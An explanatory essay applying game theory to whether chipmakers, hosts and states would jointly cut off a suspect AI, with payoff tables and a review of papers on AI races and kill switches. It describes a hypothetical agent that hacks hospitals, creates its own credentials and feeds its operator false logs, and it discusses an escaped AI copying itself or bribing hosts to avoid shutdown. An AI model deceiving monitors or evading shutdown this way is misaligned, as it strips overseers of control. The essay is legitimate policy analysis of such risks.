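# Joint refusal to serve a suspect AI: assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

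## The decision to cut off a suspect AI, and the games used to describe it

An AI system depends on other people for chips, data-centre space and power, a network connection, and permission from the states where its machines are located. If the operator loses control of the system, anyone who provides one of these can in principle withdraw it. A *suspect AI* is an AI system that some evidence suggests, but does not prove, is acting outside human control or against human interests. A *supplier* is any party whose service the AI needs, such as a chipmaker, cloud or data-centre firm, network operator or state. *Joint refusal* means that all or most suppliers withhold service from the same AI at the same time.

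Whether suppliers would refuse together depends on what each stands to gain or lose and what each expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, describes their position in two main ways. In an *assurance game*, each supplier would rather refuse if the others do, and would fail to refuse only because it doubts that they will. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each would rather keep serving whatever the others do, so joint refusal fails even though every supplier would be better off with it.

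### An agent on rented hardware

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced AI model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where many customers rent space for computers. Under the licence, the original model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account and extracts payments that it labels consulting fees. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows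 nothing wrong.

Those logs would make the evidence disputable. Suppose the victims trace the intrusions to the data centre, and the firm, reading its records in good faith, denies everything. The data-centre operator, the companies that carry its traffic, the hosts with spare capacity that the agent might move to, and the governments concerned would all have to act on strong but contested evidence.

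Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) accepts that AI agents evaded their software containment in three major incidents, but rejects the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, points out that people would have to decide when to use a kill switch, perhaps before they had all the information.

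Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs, from the most precise and cheapest to the bluntest and costliest.

| Rung | Step | Who acts | Why the step might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
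| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | There are many private parties to reach, one missed path is a problem, and legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
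| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

In the hypothetical case, rung 2 fails because no complete list of the agent's credentials exists, and rung 3 fails because of the licence. More generally, Colgan and colleagues see four ways in which every measure short of the grid could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable AI could also cause these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent. Game theory is useful for analysing unwillingness, and hesitation while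 each party waits for the rest, but has little to offer on stolen credentials.

Companies' willingness to cut off a suspect AI would matter less if the state could cut the power itself. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do so quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site in this sort of emergency. By the time a court ordered a disconnection, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Disconnection also might not work, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

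The finding covers only American authority over a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines. The white paper concedes that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. And if an agent can move to new machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order, a shutdown is unlikely to work at all. In the middle range that the white paper considers, a great deal depends on private firms voluntarily refusing service. If they don't, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, with the power grid as a weak backstop.

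Congress could change this by passing the proposed Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model and would require developers to keep the technical means to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026. A duty on developers would do little in the Brown case, where the original developer has no control over the agent. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that a lack of technical means is the main obstacle. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs.

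### Four payoffs and two tables

To see how such costs shape the decision, take two hosting companies, A and B. The suspect agent runs on both, and either could carry its whole workload, so the agent stops only if both refuse. (Where a supplier has no substitute, its refusal alone stops the AI and the sums below do not apply.) Each company can refuse or serve, which gives each of them four possible payoffs:

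- **T**, for serving while the other refuses
- **R**, when both refuse
- **P**, when both serve
- **S**, for refusing while the other serves

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. Textbooks call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect"; here, cooperating means refusing to serve the suspect AI, and defecting means serving it.

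A choice is *dominant* if it is better for a party whatever the other party does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose the agent's operator pays each company 2 if both serve the agent, or pays 4 to one company that does all the work. While the agent runs, its attacks cost each company 3, whichever one hosts it. If both refuse, the agent stops and neither company gains or loses anything. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

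**Prisoner's dilemma (the agent's attacks cost each company 3)**

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A serves** | 1, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 1 by serving and 0 by refusing. If B serves, A gets −1 by serving and −3 by refusing. Serving is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Both serve and get −1, though each would have gotten 0 if both had refused. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T (1) > R (0) > P (−1) > S (−3).

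Suppose next that the agent is more dangerous, so that its attacks cost each company 5. The fees stay as they were.

**Assurance game (the agent's attacks cost each company 5)**

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **A serves** | −1, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B refuses, A now does better to refuse as well, since the extra fee no longer covers the damage. If B serves, A still does better to serve, because the agent will run anyway and serving earns A the fee. The two Nash equilibria are joint refusal and joint service, and both companies prefer joint refusal. The two tables differ in one number, not in how public-spirited the companies are.

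Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two incentives to defect "greed" and "fear". Greed is T minus R, the gain from serving when the other refuses. Fear is P minus S, the loss that a party avoids by serving when the other serves. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 1 and fear is 2. In the assurance game, fear is still 2 but greed is −1, so no party wants to serve if the others refuse, but each still worries about being the only one to refuse.

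With different payoffs, the same two companies could be in other games. In a *Harmony game*, each company does best by refusing, whatever the other does. This would be the case here if a fine for serving exceeded the fee. In *Deadlock*, each does best by serving, whatever the other does, and both prefer joint service to joint refusal. This would be the case here if the agent's attacks cost each company only 1.

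### How confident a supplier must be

The parties in an assurance game may not reach its good equilibrium. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will refuse. With the numbers in the second table, A's expected payoff is −5(1 − *p*) from refusing, because A loses 5 if B serves, and −*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from serving. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, so A should refuse only if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will too.

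That standard is demanding, because a company with no idea what its rival will do, and which therefore treats the two possibilities as equally likely, expects a payoff of −2.5 from refusing and −2 from serving, so it serves. Game theorists call joint service the *risk-dominant* equilibrium of such a game, meaning the safer choice when a party is unsure what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that when both sides have the same payoffs, the test is whether T + P is greater than R + S. Here T + P is −4 and R + S is −5, so joint service is risk-dominant.

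The required confidence has a general formula:

*p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

The threshold rises with fear and falls as exploiting the other's refusal becomes less attractive. If the agent's attacks cost each company 10 instead of 5, A needs to be only a quarter confident in B, and joint refusal becomes the safer choice. The threshold varies just as much in textbook examples. It is exactly one half in Clifton's example of an assurance game and three quarters in the version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), which has payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Skyrms comments that rational players can coordinate on the better outcome but need "a measure of trust" to do so. How much trust they need depends on the payoffs and can't be inferred from the name of the game.

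A very cautious supplier might ignore probabilities and compare only the worst outcome of each choice. It would then keep serving in every assurance game, since refusing alone is always the worst outcome. This rule seems too pessimistic here because it suits contests in which the opponent wants you to lose. In an assurance game, a supplier that refuses wants the other to refuse too.

### Where the names come from

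Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. They worked at RAND, where mathematicians were applying the young field of game theory to military strategy. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether real people would settle on a Nash equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Many writers also credit Tucker with the name, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

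The assurance game is also commonly called the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World’s a Stag* dates to 1755. In the passage, a group of hunters is after a deer. Each knows that he must stay at his post, but if a hare runs past he will chase it, and will care little that his companions lose their prey. Rousseau left out most of the details a game theorist would want, such as what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer. Skyrms fills the gaps by assuming that any hunter can catch a hare alone but none can catch a deer alone. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

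The term "assurance" comes from the economist Amartya Sen. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) compares two situations while considering how much a society should save for the future. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) restates them. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. In the "assurance problem", contributing is a person's best choice if and only if everyone else contributes. Writers on AI have since applied both games mainly to the race to build advanced systems, which is a different decision from refusing to serve one.

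### Why the label matters

Suppose B proves to A that it has cut the agent off. In the assurance game, A then refuses too, and neither has any reason to reverse its decision. Suppliers in that position need ways to convince one another, such as sharing their evidence about the AI, announcing in advance what would make them refuse, and letting outsiders verify that they have withdrawn service. In the prisoner's dilemma, A keeps serving the agent despite the same proof, because it now knows it can collect the whole fee of 4.

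Companies in a prisoner's dilemma will jointly refuse only if somebody changes the payoffs, for example a government that fines any company serving the agent. In the first table, a fine between 1 and 2 removes the gain from serving alone, but A still does better by serving if it expects B to serve. The result is an assurance game, in which the companies still have to trust each other to refuse. With a fine above 2, refusing is best for A whatever B does. Paying companies the same amounts to refuse would have the same effect.

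Repeated dealings can change the payoffs without any government. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each round and a 60% chance, after every round, that the players will meet again. Suppose each player can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each in total, while someone who defects against a conditional cooperator expects 7. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector expects 4. These are the payoffs of an assurance game. Skyrms says the prospect of future dealings has transformed the problem of cooperation without solving it, and a player still has to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better bet. If the chance of another round drops below one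 half, the repeated game is no longer an assurance game.

Hosting companies deal with the same rivals over many customers and incidents, which might help them cooperate in refusing service. It would help less with an AI that could do irreversible damage, because they could not count on a later chance to punish any company that kept serving it.

Mistaking one game for the other can therefore lead officials to choose the wrong policy. If they mistake a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, they may spend their effort on hotlines and inspections that mainly show each host when its rival has turned the AI away and the business is there to take. If they mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, they may wait years for a law on penalties when a credible exchange of promises would have been enough.

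## The case that refusal is an assurance game

People who see refusal mainly as a problem of trust start from the fact that an AI that had escaped human control could harm anyone, including the companies that kept it running. A cloud firm that goes on hosting such an AI after its competitors have stopped wins some business, but the AI may attack the firm's own network next, and in the worst case no one would survive. So a firm that expected its competitors to refuse would want to refuse as well, as in an assurance game.

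The fullest versions of this argument concern the race to build advanced AI, where cooperating means holding back and defecting means building as fast as possible. They don't deal with suppliers, so applying them to refusal takes further steps. They are also disputed. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, analyses the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

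### When winning is worth little

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three small games. The first is an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs a player 1, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. Building is best whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second game, which Grace calls the suicide race, both players lose everything if either one builds. Neither has a reason to build, even if the other does, because building would only add a cost of 1 to a total loss.

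The third game is halfway between the other two. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, and otherwise the ordinary arms race goes ahead. A player who builds alone loses 1 for building and has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so the expected payoff is −1.

**A race with a 50% chance of destruction (A's payoff first)**

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
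| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, which makes this an assurance game. With the same costs and prizes, the arms race becomes an assurance game once the chance of destruction passes 45%, and above 90% building is a mistake whatever the other player does. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. Even with a 50% chance of destruction, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will too.

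At the extreme, coordination might need no agreement. Grace notes that almost everyone refrains from eating sand, without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If building a certain kind of AI were clearly bad for whoever built it, spreading good information might be most of what is needed. Grace made the same case in a 2023 article for Time, which compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one of them reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be safer to sprint first, being the more careful runner. The danger comes from what each person expects Bob to do, since nobody gains by being the only one to break the ice.

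### The same assumptions, turned against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for this conclusion from premises that supporters of a race already accept. They criticize the proposal that the United States should build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, before China does. They grant, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions the proposal depends on.

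One assumption is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to increase that state's military power very suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual increase. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other assumption is that states understand this and put their own survival first, a view that international relations scholars call defensive realism.

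If both are true, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres or chip plants before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the construction and electricity it would need. Or the rivals might hold off because they expected to win, which implies a race so close that no one would have time for safety.

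If the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but they argue that the military assumption makes the risk worse in two ways. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that made it, and the sudden leap that gives it this power would leave very little time to develop methods of control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard loss of control as the danger that sets an AI race apart from earlier arms races, since the AI itself might end up dominating every state.

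The last danger is that winning the race would make a domestic coup much easier, because whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but that would make holding back best in every case, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better bet, so they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But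 the threshold is this low because of the large gap between 10 and 2, and they chose those numbers to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them.

They also give an example in which a state races despite a serious risk to humanity. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese advantage just as bad as losing control. It builds because 10% is less than 20%, and it is driven by fear of China rather than the attraction of winning. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%, the same government with the same priorities would stop.

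Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a weaker result with a similar argument. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not bring dominance.

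They say that racing is then no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. For this to be an assurance game, something has to make holding back the better choice when the rival also holds back. They suggest that cooperation would bring further benefits, and mention in a footnote that extinction might be substantially worse than domination by a rival.

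### How likely disaster has to be

How much worse it would be turns out to settle which game the parties are in. Papenhausen (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that credits Grace with making the point earlier, works out exactly where the change happens. The model has three quantities:

- *W*, the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control
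- *D*, the (negative) value of doom, meaning that the winner loses control of its AI
- *q*, the probability of doom if anyone builds

The loser of a race that ends well loses as much as the winner gains, so its payoff is −*W*. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The first superintelligence prevails over any later one, so only the winner's control of its AI matters.

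| Outcome for one side | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **T**: it builds alone | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* |
| **R**: neither builds | 0 |
| **P**: both build | *qD* |
| **S**: only the other builds | −(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* |

A side that expects its rival to hold back should compare T with R. Building alone is the worse choice when (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* is below zero, that is, when *q*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

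*q* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

A side that expects its rival to build should compare P with S. Building is better by (1 − *q*)*W*, which is positive unless doom is certain. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it.

If doom, meaning losing control of the future, is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Papenhausen was partly answering Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that mutual restraint cannot hold unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. The formula gives a threshold of 50% or more only if doom is no worse than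 winning is good, and Papenhausen thinks 9 times as bad is a conservative guess.

Ash's worry about coming second has no effect on the threshold, even though most people cite fear of losing as the reason to race. The threshold depends on whether a side would want to build when its rival holds back, and in that case either it builds and finishes first or nobody builds. The loss from coming second, however terrible, appears only in P and S, the two cases in which the rival builds.

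The parties need more trust when losing is worse. Suppose doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 20%. A side should hold back if it is more than 44% confident that the other will. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence would rise to 62%, but the game would still be an assurance game.

Crossing the threshold does not make restraint easy. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 11%, just over the threshold, each side needs to be about 90% confident that the other will show restraint. Joint restraint becomes the safer choice only when the probability passes 18%. Papenhausen claims that an agreement above the threshold is feasible in game-theoretic terms, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to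 a moratorium.

### From building an AI to serving one

None of this work was about refusing to serve an AI system that already exists. Grace comes close, listing the choices of companies that sell computing power among the possible ways to slow AI down, but the aim there is to slow research. What follows applies these writers' reasoning to suppliers, using figures that are not theirs.

Suppose the two hosting companies described earlier aren't sure the AI is dangerous. In Papenhausen's formula, *W* is then the 4 that a sole host earns from a harmless AI, *D* is the host's net result if the AI is dangerous, and *q* is the probability that it is. In the earlier assurance game, the agent did 5 of damage to each company, so a sole host ended up with −1. This gives a threshold of 4/5, so a company would have to be more than 80% sure that the AI was dangerous before it lost interest in being the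 only host. If the AI could do 40 of damage, leaving a sole host with −36, the threshold would be 10%. With damage of 400, it would be 1%.

The same calculation can also produce Deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. With damage of 40, two companies that put the probability below 5% are in Deadlock, because both would rather share the fees than refuse together. Between 5% and 10% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% they are in an assurance game. At 20%, a company does better by refusing if it is only slightly more than one-third confident that the other will refuse.

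Refusal arguably fits the assurance game better than racing does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that help AI companies cooperate on developing AI responsibly. One is trust, and the other four concern payoffs: large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that takes advantage of the others, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. A data-centre operator that is the only one willing to host a highly dangerous AI gains at most a lucrative contract, whereas the winner of a race to superintelligence might dominate the world. If the operator is the only one to refuse, it loses a customer but doesn't risk its independence, as it might by dropping out of a race. Both the gain from serving alone and the loss from refusing alone are small compared with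 the harm from a catastrophe.

Suppliers would also be judging a particular system, whereas the *q* in the race models is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and people may disagree about it for years. A few days of evidence about break-ins and falsified logs could move many suppliers past the threshold at about the same time.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that *D* is large for the supplier itself. The race models assume that losing control is a disaster for every party. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* calls the risk non-excludable, meaning that the winner can't escape it either. That is reasonable for an AI that might disempower humanity, but much less so for the agent in the Brown University case, which has every reason to leave its hosts alone. A host might suffer lawsuits and bad press, but most of the damage would fall on other people, and the formula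 counts only the damage to the host. So the optimists' argument is strongest for the most dangerous AIs and may not hold for less dangerous ones.

States are an awkward case too. A government that lets a suspect AI run because it hopes for a military advantage has a much larger *W* than a landlord collecting rent. Its decision resembles the race itself, and Katzke and Futerman's reasoning applies with few changes.

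### Whether decision-makers would weigh the danger this way

Even if a rogue AI would ruin everyone, the people in charge might not act on that. The formula depends on what decision-makers actually value, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that the argument for restraint fails if they pursue output or power without weighing the risk. Grace warned in Time that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a lot about which company wins, though it matters little to everyone else.

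Papenhausen replies by citing the stated views of people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that it is probably not negligible. All but Musk signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Papenhausen argues that, given these views, an agreement should be possible.

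These statements are good evidence that the speakers take the danger seriously, but they don't say how they would weigh doom against winning, and the formula depends on that too. A probability of 10% is enough if doom is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good. One reader of the post objected that someone who expects a friendly superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning almost as much as survival, because they would otherwise die of old age. Papenhausen doubted that government officials think this way but allowed that the heads of AI labs very well might. The statements also come from developers, and a chipmaker, network operator or data centre owner may see the risk quite differently, even if many AI researchers report similar worries in surveys.

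The fact that companies are plainly racing is not decisive evidence against the optimists, either. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) answers that this doesn't prove racing is in their interest. Several cities may be dragging wooden horses through their gates without checking for soldiers, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first. Similarly, a host that kept serving a dangerous AI might have misjudged its own interests. This is a fair point about payoffs, but it offers little reassurance about what the host will do.

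A better reply to the objection might be that companies don't need to care about humanity. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that want only profit. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

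When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The middle range then covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1 per unit of time in the model.

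Fudenberg and Koh's result is about racing, but the motive would apply to any supplier whose business a disaster would destroy. Even a host with no concern for humanity would want its customers alive and its data centres intact. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms find it harder to sustain restraint when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A host that could secretly serve a suspect AI would have a similar opportunity, collecting fees until the others found out.

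## The case that refusal is a prisoner's dilemma

Pessimists about joint refusal can accept that a rogue AI might ruin everyone, but they doubt that a self-interested supplier would give this risk much weight compared with the reward for keeping the AI as a customer. They make four arguments, which mostly come from writing about AI developers and need adapting to suppliers. Two concern what a supplier gains by serving the AI, and two concern how little of the damage the supplier would bear.

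### Taking the rivals' business

If several hosts refuse a suspect AI and one doesn't, that one collects the whole fee. It may also attract customers who prefer a host that never cuts anyone off. A host that expects a competitor to take the account may conclude that refusing would cost it money without making anyone safer.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) describes the same pressure on AI developers. A firm that moves computing power and money from new capabilities to safety risks falling behind rivals that don't. Friedman's example is Elon Musk, who held back on humanoid robots and AI for fear of making the Terminator real, then decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and went ahead at full speed.

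Optimists can answer that this reasoning assumes a rival will serve. If the others have refused, the AI stops unless this host serves it, so the host must weigh the whole fee against the damage that serving would cause.

### What the AI can offer

A suspect AI looking for a host can raise the reward for serving it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a rogue AI that still depended on human labour might pay people or companies to act for it. It could get the money through crime. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), an escaped AI could copy the hacking and cryptocurrency theft that have brought North Korea billions.

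The suspect AI could also offer research, or offer a state military help. CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (2026) is about how hard it is to align AI for national security, but it describes the most advanced models as potentially transformative for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning. It adds that China's armed forces want to build such models into their command and intelligence systems.

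A modest increase in the AI's bribe can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier game, the AI did 5 of damage to each of two hosts and paid 4 to a sole host. Suppose it instead offers 6 to a sole host, or 3 to each if both serve. Serving alone now brings 1, while joint refusal still brings 0. If one host is enough to keep the AI running, the AI can offer everything it has to whichever host is most tempted.

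The obvious reply is that an AI that has escaped its operator's control may not keep its promises. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a mutually beneficial deal is possible with a useful AI too weak to disempower people. A more capable AI could offer more, but it would also have less need to honour the deal.

### Private gain and shared harm

A supplier that expects terrible damage may still expect most of it to fall on other people. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, explains why societies spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Survival is a global public good. A country that makes its AI systems or laboratories safer protects every other country too but pays the full cost itself, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Companies have a similar problem because new capabilities earn them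 profits, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to rivals and future generations.

The temptation to defect can grow with the number of parties, a point *The Tragedy of Productivity* takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If the gain from defecting and the total harm are fixed, each party's share of the harm shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a host can earn 4 by serving an AI that will do 1,000 of damage, shared equally. Among 100 parties, the host's share is 10, so it does better to refuse. Among 1,000 parties, its share is 1, so it serves, although the total damage is 250 times its gain.

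Optimists can reply that death can't be divided in this way as money can, because if an AI killed everyone, each person would lose a whole life. The Treasury lecture cites a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which people who care nothing for future generations would still want to spend over 8% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI. But that figure is for a whole society, and each member would still prefer the others to pay.

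### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

A company cannot lose more than it has, so once the damage it causes exceeds what it can pay, it has no financial reason to prevent further damage. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages it owes, and Friedman argues that every leading AI firm would be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company that made it and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

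This weakens the optimists' claim that suppliers will want to refuse once the possible damage is large enough. In the earlier example, raising the possible damage from 40 to 400 lowered the chance of danger at which a host would no longer want to serve alone from 10% to 1%. But a host worth only 50 can lose only 50, so its threshold stays at 8% however far the possible damage exceeds that amount.

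Limited liability doesn't rule out restraint. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their own future profits in a disaster, but they still hold back if the risk is high enough. Directors also know that a disaster could kill them, and limited liability protects only their savings.

Lawmakers could also raise the limit. Friedman proposes that when a leading AI firm causes more damage than it can pay for, the other firms in the industry should cover the rest, with the riskiest paying most. Each firm would then have a financial reason to watch the others. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, calls for strict liability, which would make developers pay for a catastrophe even if they had not been negligent. Victims could then win in court more easily, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay them. Both proposals target AI developers, so a legislature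 would have to extend them to influence hosts and chipmakers.

### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues reduce the conflict between reward and danger to one inequality. Their subject is the race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets to AGI first. The model has four quantities:

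- *A*, the payoff for getting there first
- *B*, the payoff for coming second, which still includes the benefits of adopting the technology
- *c*, the cost to each country if either accelerates, from dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war
- *x*, the chance that a cautious country still wins when the other accelerates, which is less than one half

*A* and *B* are amounts, not the two hosting companies. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues give only the formulas, so the last column illustrates them with example values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3.

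| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **T**: it accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 76 − *c* |
| **R**: neither accelerates | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 |
| **P**: both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 60 − *c* |
| **S**: only the other accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 44 − *c* |

Comparing T with R shows that a country gains by accelerating alone when:

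(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the value of a head start. In the example, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and winning is worth 80 more than coming second, so the head start is worth 16. If *c* is less than 16, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 10, for instance, each country would get 60 if both held back, but either could get 66 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 50.

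If *c* is more than 16, the race becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which with these payoffs is an assurance game. When *c* is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 56, so it does better to hold back if it trusts its rival to hold back too.

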